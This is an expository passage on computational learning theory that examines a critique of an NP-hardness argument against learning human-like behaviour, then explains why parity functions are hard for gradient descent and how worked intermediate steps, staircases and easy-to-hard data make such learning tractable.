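The limit on program size leaves another gap, which is easier to close. In the second case of Perfect-vs-Chance, no program of up to k bits predicts well, but a longer program might. The proof therefore does not cover a developer who can use more memory than the smallest adequate program needs, just as Blum and Rivest's theorem does not cover a developer who adds hidden units. Assuming that one-way functions exist would close this gap, because no efficient learner can predict a pseudorandom function, however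 large its program, but it would not answer the objection about D.

### Could human behaviour be hard to learn?

Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that D isn't completely arbitrary in the proof, because it must be possible to sample from D in polynomial time. According to Guerzhoy, both the paper and a social media post by van Rooij imply that this restriction is significant. It excludes some unrealistic distributions, but he points out that it still allows many behaviours that people never produce. For example, it allows a distribution of gibberish, or one whose behaviours come from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is believed intractable to reverse.

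There seems to be no fuller reply. Guerzhoy (2026) discusses the theorem again in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* but mentions no response to his critique, which he lists as published in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that carried the original paper. Van Rooij and Guest have continued to warn psychologists against relying on AI. Radboud University, where both work, quotes van Rooij in connection with a 2026 article of theirs as saying that researchers cannot treat AI as a "cheat code".

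A better defence would start from the fact that a person with pen, paper and enough patience can carry out any algorithm, including a cipher. If human behaviour includes the results of arbitrary algorithms, it includes functions that no efficient learner can acquire.

Guerzhoy doubts that this works. Human working memory is small, so people usually write down the intermediate steps of a long calculation, and data that included those steps might be much easier to learn from. Removing the steps may make the learning problem hard but uninteresting. Nobody can predict messages encrypted with a secret one-time pad (a random key as long as the message) if the data omits the pad, but this is unsurprising and tells us little about intelligence. It is also unclear that people execute arbitrary algorithms rather than known ones and close variants. In the extreme case, the training data might contain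 code for every algorithm that people use, which would probably make learning tractable.

Cryptographers have studied a form of this problem. In *Learning to Impersonate*, a learner watches someone interact with a partner and then tries to take that person's place. The person has a secret state that the learner cannot see, and the difficulty of the task is closely tied to the existence of one-way functions. If such functions exist, two people who share a key can use it to recognise each other, and no efficient eavesdropper can pass as either of them. But another human without the key would also fail, so failing to impersonate one particular person would not make an AI system less human-like than anyone else.

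The choice of learning method is another barrier to a general proof. Every method has inductive biases, or built-in tendencies to find some patterns more easily than others. On arbitrary problems no bias is better than another, but convolutional networks, for example, suit natural images well. Guerzhoy argues that a proof would have to show that no possible bias suits human behaviour. An earlier report on the theorem in Neerlandistiek (2024), covering a talk by van Rooij, described learning a model of human cognition as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Choosing an architecture that suits the data is such an assumption.

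Guerzhoy says explicitly that he has not proved that learning human-like behaviour is tractable. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable.

In his later paper, Guerzhoy offers an argument on the other side. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, and he would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than accept the unlikely event. But these aren't the only options, because evolution may have had enough organisms and time for a very large search. Evolution also differs from Dr. Ingenia's task, since there were no samples of human behaviour to imitate.

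### What a repaired proof would need

Repairing the proof would require the premise that some part of human behaviour is intractable to predict on average when situations arise as often as they do in real life, even for a learner that can draw on everything else people do. That part would also have to be large enough to keep every efficient learner below the required standard.

The low standard, which made the theorem look strong, is a problem here. Suppose that 10% of human behaviour were completely unpredictable and the rest were easy to learn. A learner that mastered the easy 90% would comfortably pass. Even a program that had learned nothing could probably pass, because a person might say "I don't know" in a great many situations, which isn't true of most strings of bits. In the example with 1,024 behaviours, a program that always said "I don't know" would pass if a person might say that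 in just 7% of situations. Unless such all-purpose responses became vanishingly rare in longer situations, AI-by-Learning, taken literally, would be easy for the human distribution.

A repaired proof would therefore also need a stricter standard, one that a program that always gives the same response could not meet. Under a standard of 95% agreement with human behaviour, the task would be intractable if 10% of that behaviour were too hard to learn to predict. But failing a stricter standard would matter less, because people differ from one another, and a standard that most humans would fail when imitating their neighbours would be a poor definition of human-like.

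Even then, the theorem would be about imitating people. AI-by-Learning scores a program by whether a person might have done the same thing. A chess program that finds winning moves no human would consider scores badly by this measure, even though it plays better than people do. Mathematical proofs and computer code can also be judged without regard to who produced them. A system could match or exceed people on many such tasks while choosing different words and making different kinds of mistakes. Showing that training cannot produce such a system would require hardness results for the tasks themselves.

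Even if the theorem were repaired, it would not support a forecast for the next few decades. Such a forecast would require knowing how many operations are needed for situations of the size people actually face, and NP-hardness does not give that number.

The theorem would matter most where human behaviour is the standard, for instance when psychologists replace the participants in an experiment with a language model. Van Rooij and colleagues object to this practice, and they have an argument, independent of the theorem, against using it to draw conclusions about the mind. Many different algorithms sort a list correctly, so we can't tell from the sorted list which one produced it. Similarly, a model that gave exactly the answers people give might still arrive at them by a different process.

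## Parity functions, which networks can represent but gradient descent struggles to learn

Theorists have proved that parity functions are hard for gradient descent to learn, without assuming that P and NP differ or that any cipher is secure. A parity function depends on a set S of the n input bits, which is kept secret from the learner. The label of an input is 1 if an odd number of the bits in S are 1, and 0 otherwise. If S = {1, 3}, for example, the input 110 has label 1 and the input 111 has label 0. The learner receives random inputs with their labels and must predict the labels of new ones.

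Each input bit is an independent fair coin toss, so all the difficulty comes from not knowing S. Blum and Rivest, by contrast, arranged the data for their three-unit network to encode a puzzle.

### A small network for parity

Suppose S has k bits, and let s be the number of them that are 1. A network with one hidden layer of k ReLUs can compute

max(0, s) − 2 max(0, s − 1) + 2 max(0, s − 2) − 2 max(0, s − 3) + …

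with one term for each unit. As s grows, the total zigzags between 0 and 1. At s = 3 it is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and at s = 4 it is 4 − 6 + 4 − 2 = 0. For the parity of 50 bits, this network has 50 hidden units and about 2,600 weights. Even one unit can be enough. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, used single units whose output is a sine wave of the weighted sum, and such a unit can represent the parity of any number of bits.

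### Why the gradient barely depends on the target

Suppose the true set is {1, 2, 3} and a learner guesses {1, 2, 4}. The two parity functions agree exactly when bits 3 and 4 are equal, which happens half the time. So the guess is no more accurate than a coin toss, even though it has two of the three bits right. The same is true for any two different sets. With labels of +1 and −1, the product of their parity functions averages to 0, so the functions are uncorrelated.

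Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out what this means for training. Let h(x) be the target function, p(x) the network's output, and g(x) the rate at which that output changes when one particular weight changes. With squared error, the average gradient for that weight is the average of

(p(x) − h(x)) g(x).

The part with p(x) doesn't depend on the target. The target affects the gradient only through the average of h(x) g(x), its correlation with g.

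The parity functions are uncorrelated with one another, so they behave like perpendicular directions in space. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of an arrow's components along perpendicular directions add up to at most the arrow's squared length. Likewise, the squared correlations of g with all the parity functions add up to at most the average of g². If there are M possible targets, the mean squared correlation is therefore at most 1/M of that average. Summing over the network's weights gives the bound of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which is that the mean squared variation of the gradient across targets is at most G²/M, where G² is the average of g² for each weight, summed over all the weights.

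This bound holds at every setting of the weights and for any differentiable network, however deep or wide. For n = 50, the number of possible targets depends on what the learner knows about the size of S:

| Size of the secret set | Possible targets | Fewest examples that could identify it | Typical gradient signal, as a fraction of G | Statistical queries needed at tolerance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
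| 3 bits | 19,600 | 15 | at most 1/140 | at least 2 |
| 10 bits | 1.03 × 10¹⁰ | 34 | at most 1/101,000 | at least 1 million |
| unknown | 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | 50 | at most 1/34 million | at least 110 billion |

The third column comes from counting. Each label carries one bit, so 14 labels can distinguish at most 2¹⁴ = 16,384 targets, which is too few for 19,600. Even in the hardest row, a few dozen examples contain nearly enough information to identify S, so the difficulty is computational.

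Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on this task, using one hidden layer with ten ReLUs for every input bit, far more than needed to represent any parity function. Learning slowed as the number of input bits grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

The last column of the table comes from a theorem that Michael Kearns published in 1998. In his model, a learner can only make statistical queries and cannot look at individual examples. Each query returns the average of some quantity over the data, to within a tolerance τ. Kearns proved that no such learner can learn parity functions efficiently.

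In one standard argument for the theorem, an unhelpful respondent answers every query as if the labels were coin tosses. This answer is acceptable for any target whose correlation with the query is smaller than τ. By the Pythagorean argument, at most 1/τ² targets have a larger correlation, so each query rules out at most that many. When the tolerance τ is 0.01, the limit is 10,000 targets per query.

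Gradient descent fits this model when it averages over large batches, because each entry in an averaged gradient is the answer to a statistical query. An average over N examples has an error of about 1/√N, so a query with tolerance τ takes about 1/τ² examples. The total number of operations must therefore be at least roughly the number of possible targets. There are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 bits out of 1,000, and that many operations would be more than 10¹⁴ times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. Ordinary gradient descent on random bits therefore could not realistically find a parity function of this size.

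The problem also arises with continuous inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a 2016 theorem by Ohad Shamir about targets that apply a periodic function, such as a sine wave, to a weighted sum of the inputs. If the inputs have a smooth distribution, the gradient signal again becomes exponentially small as the number of inputs and the size of the secret weights grow.

### Finding the secret set by algebra

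Another method finds S almost immediately. Let each unknown sᵢ be 1 if bit i is in S and 0 if it is not. Every example then gives a linear equation in which 1 + 1 = 0. With three input bits, suppose the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1 and 111 with label 0. They give

s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Adding the first and third equations gives s₃ = 1. It follows that s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so S = {1, 3}. This is Gaussian elimination, the method schools teach for simultaneous equations, and it takes about n³ operations. For 50 bits, 60 random examples determine S with a probability above 99.9%, and the elimination takes about 125,000 operations. For 1,000 bits, it takes about a billion, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

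Learning parity from clean labels is therefore tractable, although it is hard for gradient descent. The elementary bound implies that whatever training reliably finds is tractable to find. Parity shows that the converse is false, because ordinary training misses some solutions that a short program would find.

Wrong labels make elimination much less useful, because each wrong label is a false equation and elimination spreads the error to the others. If 10% of labels are wrong, 50 randomly chosen equations are all correct about once in 200 attempts. With 50 bits, one could therefore keep trying new sets of equations and test each answer on further examples. With 1,000 bits, the chance that 1,000 equations are all correct is below one in 10⁴⁵. Better methods exist, but no published one runs in polynomial time. If S has only k bits, one can test every set of that size, which takes about nᵏ steps.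 Barak and colleagues report that researchers believe any method must take a number of steps equal to n raised to some power proportional to k, even when very few labels are wrong. Several cryptographic schemes depend on this belief.

Gradient descent copes with noise better than Gaussian elimination does, because wrong labels weaken the average signal without changing its direction. Barak and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden units to find 3 bits out of 50. The networks still learned the right bits when 49% of the labels were wrong, though they took much longer. At that noise level, the correlation between label and target falls to a fiftieth of its normal value, and detecting it takes about 2,500 times as many examples. Barak and colleagues treat this result as evidence that the networks were not carrying out Gaussian elimination, which would have failed.

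### Networks built to imitate other algorithms

The bound applies to the gradient averaged over all inputs, but stochastic gradient descent can use one example at a time. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon, points out that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' argument therefore does not prove that stochastic gradient descent must fail. The gradient from a single example depends on that example's bits and label, so a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity function from a list of such gradients.

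*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) showed that stochastic gradient descent can learn parity functions in polynomial time if the batches are small enough and the network starts from carefully chosen weights. Those weights can be computed in polynomial time without knowing S. More generally, the paper showed that a specially built network can imitate any efficient learning algorithm under the same conditions. Roughly, one update stores an example in weights that serve as memory, and later updates carry out the steps of the imitated algorithm, which for parity could be Gaussian elimination.

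So there is no general proof that stochastic gradient descent cannot learn parity. A proof that it fails has to make assumptions about the network, the starting weights, the batch size or the precision of the gradients. Abbe and other colleagues showed in 2021 that the statistical-query limits carry over to small batches when the gradients are not precise enough for the batch size, because rounding then hides the effect of individual examples.

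The construction does not make an ordinary network likely to learn the parity of many unknown bits. Its designer has in effect written a learning program and encoded it in the starting weights, which are normally drawn at random. Random weights could in principle encode the same program, but this is extremely unlikely. The construction also cannot do more than the algorithm it imitates, so it cannot learn a pseudorandom function or a noisy parity that no efficient algorithm can learn.

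### How ordinary networks find a few bits

Ordinary networks can learn a parity function when S is small. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network to find 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30, including networks with one hidden layer, single units with unusual activation functions, and small transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Every training step used new random examples, in batches of between 1 and 1,024. Almost every combination of network, batch size and distribution of starting weights had at least one step size at which at least 5 of 25 attempts reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. The exceptions were the transformers and the smallest possible networks, which needed batches of at least 16.

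The experiments covered about 100 million trained models, but each was tiny. A network with 50 inputs and ten hidden units has about 520 weights. Training it for 100,000 steps with batches of 32 takes about 10¹⁰ operations, by the usual formula of six operations per weight per example.

Most of the networks seemed to learn nothing for a long time, with accuracy near 50%, and then quickly reached 100%. Barak and colleagues found several reasons to reject random search as the explanation, although it would fit such a curve. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but none of a million runs did. Runs from the same starting weights also took similar times even when they used different examples. The time needed grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. A random search through weight settings would have taken time exponential in n, because the networks had no built-in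 preference for functions of only a few bits.

They explain the learning by a small bias in the gradient. For example, a ReLU whose incoming weights are all 1 is active when at least half of the inputs are +1 (again writing bits as +1 and −1). The gradient for its weight on bit i depends on how strongly a majority vote of all the bits correlates with the product of bit i and the parity of S. That product contains k − 1 bits if bit i is in S, because bit i cancels out, and k + 1 bits otherwise. A majority vote correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits, so the weights on the bits in S receive slightly larger gradients.

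For 4 secret bits among 51, the average gradient can be calculated exactly, and it is about 0.0011 for a secret bit and 0.00007 for any other. Random variation between examples hides this difference until enough of them are averaged. Averaging over roughly 400,000 examples reduces the noise in each entry of the gradient to the size of the larger average, and after several million the four secret bits' weights stand out clearly. There are about 250,000 possible sets of four bits, which is consistent with the rule that the work grows with the number of possible targets.

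The weights on the secret bits therefore keep growing during the flat part of the curve, but accuracy doesn't change until they are large enough to affect the output. Barak and colleagues detected this progress by measuring the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value. They also proved that, for a simplified architecture, the error is at least 49% for almost all of training.

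Their proof for standard networks is more limited than the experiments because it requires an even number of secret bits, specially chosen starting weights, and batches of at least about nᵏ examples. In the experiments, the power law got worse for larger n when the step size stayed the same. The results are good evidence about small problems, but it is less certain how efficiently the same networks would handle hundreds of bits.

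### What extra width does

Barak and colleagues found that beyond a certain width, adding units to a network hardly reduced the number of training steps. A random search would finish about ten times sooner with ten times as many units, because it would make ten times as many guesses at once. Training doesn't speed up this way because the units are all slowly amplifying the same weak signal.

Width can be more useful when examples are scarce. In 2023, Edelman, Goel and colleagues treated the statistical-query bound as a trade-off between data, compute, width and luck. They started each hidden unit with connections to only a few inputs. In a wide network, some unit is likely to start with connections to the right bits, so the network can learn from fewer examples. Units that start this way resemble the winning tickets that Springer and Kenyon used to explain their Game of Life results.

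Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, compare the width needed to represent a parity function with the width needed to discover it. Their measure, effective width, is the number of independent functions that the hidden units compute, to within a given accuracy, so a thousand copies of the same unit have an effective width of 1. Representing a known parity of k of the n input bits requires a width proportional to k, regardless of n. Discovering an unknown one when each gradient entry may be wrong by up to τ requires an effective width of about nᵏ⁻¹τ², ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on k.

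Their construction helps explain the formula. To find 3 bits out of 50 from very rough gradients, one could give the network a unit for each of the 1,225 pairs of bits. If the secret set is {1, 2, 3}, the unit for {1, 2} receives a strong signal from bit 3, because multiplying the parity of the first two bits by bit 3 gives the label. In the same way, the units for {1, 3} and {2, 3} reveal bits 2 and 1. For 10 secret bits, the network would need a unit for each set of nine bits, or about 2.5 billion in total. With more accurate gradients, each unit can cover a larger pool of bits, so the network needs fewer units.

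Greater accuracy requires more examples. If τ² is about 1/N after N examples, the formula means that effective width times the number of examples must reach about nᵏ⁻¹, so a narrower network has to train for longer. Singh and colleagues tested this with 3 secret bits among 5, 7, 9 or 11 input bits. They added up the effective width over all the training steps before a network succeeded, and the total grew roughly as n², as they predicted. In another test with 10 input bits, more effective width helped networks fit their training examples sooner, but beyond a certain point it no longer helped them predict new ones.

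Four small values of n are weak evidence for a power law, and the theory makes some strong assumptions. It covers only networks with one hidden layer, lets an adversary choose the errors in the gradient, and assumes that a learner that receives all zeros leaves its first layer unchanged. The formula relies on a measure of width that ignores the signs of the weights, and the general lower bound is smaller by a factor of n. Still, the separation between representing a solution and discovering it fits the other evidence, and it gives a reason why developers may need a much larger network during training than the final task requires.

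### Staircases

A small change to the target can make it far easier to learn. Write the bits as +1 and −1, so that the parity of the first three bits is the product x₁x₂x₃, and compare it with

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

The first term gives x₁ a clear correlation with the target, so gradient descent finds x₁ early. Once some units respond to x₁, the second term gives a clear signal for x₂, and then the third does the same for x₃. These are called staircase functions. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone has no lower-order terms, so training must find all three bits together.

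Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz made this precise with a measure called leap complexity. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any term of the target introduces, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. It is 1 for the staircase above and 3 for x₁x₂x₃. It is also 3 for x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, because the second term introduces three new bits. They conjectured in 2023 that, for random inputs and a target that depends on only a few bits, training time grows roughly as n to the power of the leap, or as n² if the leap is 1. They proved a version of this for some networks with one hidden layer and continuous inputs.

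For 50 inputs, n² is 2,500, while n¹⁰ is about 10¹⁷. A parity of ten bits has a leap of 10, but a staircase whose terms bring in the same ten bits one at a time has a leap of 1, and its last term is that parity. So a network could learn the parity as part of a larger function, even though learning it alone would take vastly longer. If researchers found such a parity inside a trained model, it would be more natural to look for the simpler steps in the training data, since the finding would give them no reason to conclude that training had broken the lower bound.

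Uneven inputs can help in a similar way. Suppose S has three bits, and every input bit is 1 only a quarter of the time. The label is then 1 62.5% of the time when a particular bit of S is 1, and 37.5% of the time when that bit is 0. The value of a bit outside S doesn't affect how often the label is 1, so a learner can identify S by checking one bit at a time. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parity functions efficiently from suitable uneven inputs. Real data rarely consists of independent bits that are equally likely to be 0 or 1, so there is good reason not to expect most practical tasks to be as hard as parity.

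### Saddle points in tree tensor networks

The statistical-query theorem guarantees that gradient descent will have difficulty with parity, but it doesn't describe what happens during training. If we picture the error as a landscape over the possible weights, training is a walk downhill. Training could get stuck in a local minimum, a point lower than everything nearby but not the lowest overall. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) describes a type of model in which parity is hard to learn even though, under certain conditions, no such minima exist.

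Their model is the tree tensor network. Each node in a tree holds a table of adjustable numbers, receives a short list of numbers from each node below it, and passes one list up. The output is linear in each incoming list separately, as the product xy is linear in x and in y. If lists of two numbers represent the bits 0 and 1, a node can act as any logic gate with two inputs, so the tree can compute any formula that uses each input once. The parity of n bits needs n − 1 nodes, each computing the parity of its two inputs. Because a modest tree can represent the parity of any subset of its inputs, Kearns's theorem applies to these networks too.

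Many settings of the tables compute the same function. For example, doubling every number in one table and halving every number in the next leaves the function unchanged. Furman and colleagues call a setting minimum-norm if its numbers have the smallest sum of squares among all settings that compute the same function. Their main theorem is that every minimum-norm local minimum is a global minimum, at which the network matches the target perfectly. This holds for every target the tree can represent, including parity.

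The minimum-norm condition is less restrictive than it may seem. If idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps starts from a minimum-norm setting, every later setting is minimum-norm too. A standard penalty on large weights also pushes other settings towards the condition. Without the condition, there may be local minima that are not global. Even then, any imperfect setting has a path to lower error along which the error never rises, though it may stay constant at first.

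The proof depends on unused capacity. At any point where the error is flat in every direction but the fit is imperfect, some connections in the tree carry fewer independent signals than they have room for. The minimum-norm condition ensures that the tables at both ends of such a connection ignore the same unused direction. One can then change all the tables in that part of the tree by a small amount t, using only the unused directions. If the part has N nodes, any change to fewer than N of them cancels out, but changing all N adds a term of size tᴺ to the output. Choosing this term to move the output towards the target lowers the error, so the original point was not a local minimum. Furman and colleagues checked this theorem and the one about unused capacity with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

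A saddle point is a point that is flat in every direction but has a way down. Most saddles are easy to leave because the error falls in proportion to t² along some direction. In the tree, the way down can be much flatter, because tᴺ is tiny when N is large and t is small.

Furman and colleagues found such a saddle for the parity of all n inputs. It occurs where every number in every table is ½, so the network gives "odd" and "even" equal weight for every input. Improving one node at the bottom of the tree doesn't reduce the error, because the parity of two bits doesn't help predict the parity of all n unless the rest of the tree uses it correctly. The output becomes correlated with the target only if the top node and all n/2 bottom nodes change together. The error can therefore fall by at most a constant times the distance moved, raised to the power n/2 + 1. Furman and colleagues call this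 a saddle of order at least n/2. Based on calculations for 4 and 8 inputs, they conjecture that the order is n − 2.

With 64 inputs, the power is at least 33, so moving a distance of 0.1 lowers the error by at most a constant times 10⁻³³. If the error falls as the 33rd power of the distance, starting training half as far from the saddle makes the escape take about two billion times as long. At an ordinary saddle, it adds only a fixed amount of time.

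Furman and colleagues attribute the difficulty to saddles largely by elimination. Kearns's theorem implies that some difficulty must exist, their main theorem rules out local minima as the general explanation, and the parity example shows that extremely flat saddles exist. They also note a resemblance to leap complexity, since the path down the loss surface is flatter when a network has to learn more in a single step.

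Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attributed their own training failures to gradients that contained too little information about the target, and said that local minima and saddle points did not seem to be the cause. Their account is compatible with the newer saddle-point explanation, because the gradient near a very flat saddle is almost zero and so contains almost no information about how to improve. The older explanation is more general, since its bound holds at every setting of the weights in any differentiable network. The newer one identifies a particular place where the gradient nearly vanishes and explains why a path out of it is hard to follow.

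The link between saddles and slow learning is still only a suggestion. Furman and colleagues prove that one flat saddle exists, but not that training from a typical start passes near it. Random variation between batches might also push the weights away from the saddle, and they acknowledge that even a very flat saddle may then not be enough to make training difficult. Their result also differs from Kearns's theorem, because the saddle belongs to one known target, the parity of all the inputs, while the theorem is about the parity of an unknown subset. A designer who knows the target can set every node to compute parity.

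Ordinary networks also fall outside the main theorem. The theorem requires a target that the model can match exactly, squared error averaged over all possible inputs, and connections that form a tree. Furman and colleagues give or cite counterexamples showing that the result can fail without each of these conditions, except the averaging. For instance, they cite a proof by Ziang Chen, Yingzhou Li and Jianfeng Lu that arranging the nodes in a ring can create local minima that are not global, even in networks much larger than the target needs. Standard networks use each input many times, and other researchers have proved that some of them have bad local minima. Neural networks whose units multiply two weighted sums are a closer match, because they are equivalent to tree tensor networks that can copy their inputs. Furman and colleagues suggest these networks as the natural next case but have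 not yet extended the theorem to them.

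## Learning parity and multiplication from worked steps

A parity function that gradient descent could not realistically learn from labels alone can become easy to learn when the training data also includes intermediate results. If the parity depends on 10 secret bits out of 50 input bits, there are about 1.03 × 10¹⁰ possible secret sets. Suppose each example also lists the parity of the first two secret bits, then of the first three, and so on up to all ten. With bits written as +1 and −1, the first of these results is the product of two input bits, and each later one is the product of the previous result and one new bit. The learner now has to find the right pair to multiply in each of nine small problems. There are 1,225 possible pairs for the first result, drawn from the 50 inputs, and 1,653 for the last, drawn from the 50 inputs and eight earlier results.

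The right pair always matches its running result, while a wrong pair matches half the time, so 30 examples are almost certainly enough to identify all nine pairs. The worked steps also help gradient descent. The upper limit that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved on the typical gradient signal is about 2,500 times higher for a choice among 1,653 pairs than for the original problem.

Showing fewer running results leaves more of the search to the learner:

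| Running results shown | Candidates, all steps together |
|---|---|
| After bit 10 only | 10,272,278,170 |
| After bits 5 and 10 | 20,128,220 |
| After bits 4, 7 and 10 | 750,925 |
| After every bit from the second | 12,909 |

A single hint halfway through makes the search about 500 times smaller, because the learner can solve the two halves separately, and the sizes of the two searches add instead of multiplying.

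### Proofs that steps make learning tractable

In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) gave what they describe as the first proof that intermediate results can make an unlearnable problem learnable for a neural network. They studied a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a list of numbers after each one. Each training sequence contains the input bits, the intermediate results and the answer, and the network learns to predict everything after the input. Training uses teacher forcing, which means the network always receives the correct earlier results, even where its own predictions were wrong.

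On a new input, the network has to build on its own predictions, so mistakes can accumulate. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. For example, if there are nine steps and each fails once in a thousand times, at most nine answers in a thousand will be wrong.

Their theorem requires a wide enough network and intermediate results that each depend on only a few earlier tokens. The guaranteed training time is polynomial in the sequence length but exponential in the number of tokens each step combines. For parity, they arrange the steps as a tree of two-bit parities, so each step combines two tokens. They then extend the theorem to every function an efficient algorithm can compute, because such a function has a Boolean circuit of polynomial size and each logic gate's output can serve as an intermediate result.

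This includes pseudorandom functions, which no efficient learner can acquire from inputs and outputs alone. A learner that sees the output of every gate can learn the gates one at a time and so build a working copy of the function, which is as useful as having the secret key. This doesn't make the function less secure, because only someone who already has the key can produce the gate outputs.

Wies and colleagues also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million weights, to find the parity of half the input bits. With 32 input bits, a network learned the task easily when trained on worked steps, but had learned nothing after more than two million updates without them.

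A much simpler model is enough in theory. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, considered a predictor that chooses each token by comparing weighted sums of the tokens before it. If the only tokens are 0 and 1, a single threshold unit can make each prediction. Because later units can use the outputs of earlier ones, a polynomial number of units can compute any function that has an efficient algorithm. Finding the weights of one unit from examples is tractable, so data that lists every unit's output splits the training problem into many easy ones.

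Malach calls the number of intermediate tokens a model needs for a task its length complexity. Wies and colleagues used a number of steps proportional to the number of input bits, and left open whether a fixed number could help as much. Malach showed that parity needs only about log n tokens for n input bits. For ten secret bits, four tokens can record the number of 1s in binary: whether it is at least 8, then whether the remainder is at least 4, at least 2, and at least 1. The fourth token is the parity. These tokens are more useful hints than a few running parities, because "at least 8" is correlated with every secret bit, while a parity is correlated with none.

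Malach cautions that the difficulty of learning remains, because the learner needs data that records the target's internal computation. Such long sequences may be costly or impossible to obtain.

### Learning the steps in one update

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the gradient identifies the right bits in a one-layer transformer. ("Chain of thought" means the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer.) A transformer's attention operation lets each position take a weighted average of the tokens before it. In this model, training adjusts only the attention weights. A fixed function then turns the average of two bits into their product by mapping 1 and −1 to 1, and 0 to −1, so the network only has to learn which two tokens to average at each step.

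With teacher forcing and somewhat more than d² examples of d bits each, a single large update is enough to learn any secret set whose size is a power of two. Every earlier token starts with equal weight, so the gradient contains products of three tokens, averaged over the examples. The product is always 1 when the three are an intermediate result and the two tokens that produced it, and it averages to about 0 for almost any other three. The gradient therefore identifies the right pair for every step at once.

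The network can also learn from its own intermediate results. This takes log₂ k updates for k secret bits, but it requires a filter that blanks out later steps until the earlier ones work. Training still compares every step with the correct result.

Kim and Suzuki tested these methods on 64-bit inputs with up to 32 secret bits, using 100,000 examples. With 32 secret bits, a network trained only on final labels learned nothing. A network that learned from its own steps without the filter improved at the steps but never at the final answer, because a final parity is no better than a guess if the steps before it are unreliable. Networks trained with either teacher forcing or the filter solved the problem.

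Their proof of what happens without steps is weaker than this contrast suggests. It lets an adversary choose small errors in the gradient, and the minimum number of updates it establishes is exponential only if the number of examples is too. With about d¹² examples, that minimum is only about the fourth root of d.

### Easier problems as a substitute for steps

Easier problems of the same kind can help even if no example shows the intermediate results of a hard one. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) studied questions that require combining facts from the input with facts the model must already know. In their example, the input states that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and the question is what day John plays. To answer, the model must already know that a quarterback plays football.

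The formal version has N items and k hidden permutations, which are fixed ways of reshuffling the items. Each input supplies k further permutations and a starting item. The answer is the result of applying the first hidden permutation to the starting item, then the first supplied one, then the second hidden one, and so on. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can compute this. But a statistical-query learner that sees only full-length problems needs either a number of queries or a precision exponential in k, even though a number of examples roughly proportional to Nk contains enough information to learn the task.

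The problem becomes tractable if training starts with one-step problems and doubles the number of steps until it reaches k. With five items and 16 hidden permutations, there are about 1.8 × 10³³ possible combinations. But in a one-step problem, the learner can undo the supplied permutation and read off where the hidden one sends the starting item, so it has only 80 such facts to learn. The first layer learns these facts, and each later layer joins two sequences of steps that the previous layer has learned. Wang and colleagues trained a five-layer network this way, and it solved the 16-step problem perfectly.

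Wang and colleagues also prove that the problems need not come in order of difficulty. If the data mixes all the lengths, a layer receives no useful gradient until the layer before it works, so the layers still learn one after another. They note that mixed data is closer to practice, since developers often train on mixtures of easy and hard tasks.

Both proofs fix some of the weights in advance to suit the known solution, so a small experiment with a standard transformer is more relevant to ordinary training. The transformer learned to solve four-step problems from a mixture of 100,000 examples with one, two and four steps, but failed when trained only on four-step problems.

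### Multiplication with the steps gradually removed

Even a crude architecture can learn long multiplication if its training data shows every step. Malach trained a network with 775 million weights and no attention layers to multiply four-digit numbers by writing out each step, and it got 96.9% of new problems exactly right.

Written steps give a model extra labels during training and scratch paper when it runs. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) tried to keep only the first benefit by training a network to imitate the internal states of another network that wrote out its steps. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) found a simpler method that works better. For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write 48 and 360 before the answer, 408, with all digits in reverse order. The researchers then delete eight tokens of the steps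 per pass through the data, starting with the first, and keep training until the model goes straight from question to answer.

Deng and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million weights, and measured how often it got the whole product right:

| Digits in each number | Steps written out | Steps gradually removed | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 29% |
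| 5 | 100% | 95% | 1% |
| 7 | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 9 | 100% | 99% | 0% |

Memorised answers cannot explain this, since there are 8.1 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers and the training set had 808,000. The nine-digit model that answered without writing steps was also 11 times faster than the one that wrote them.

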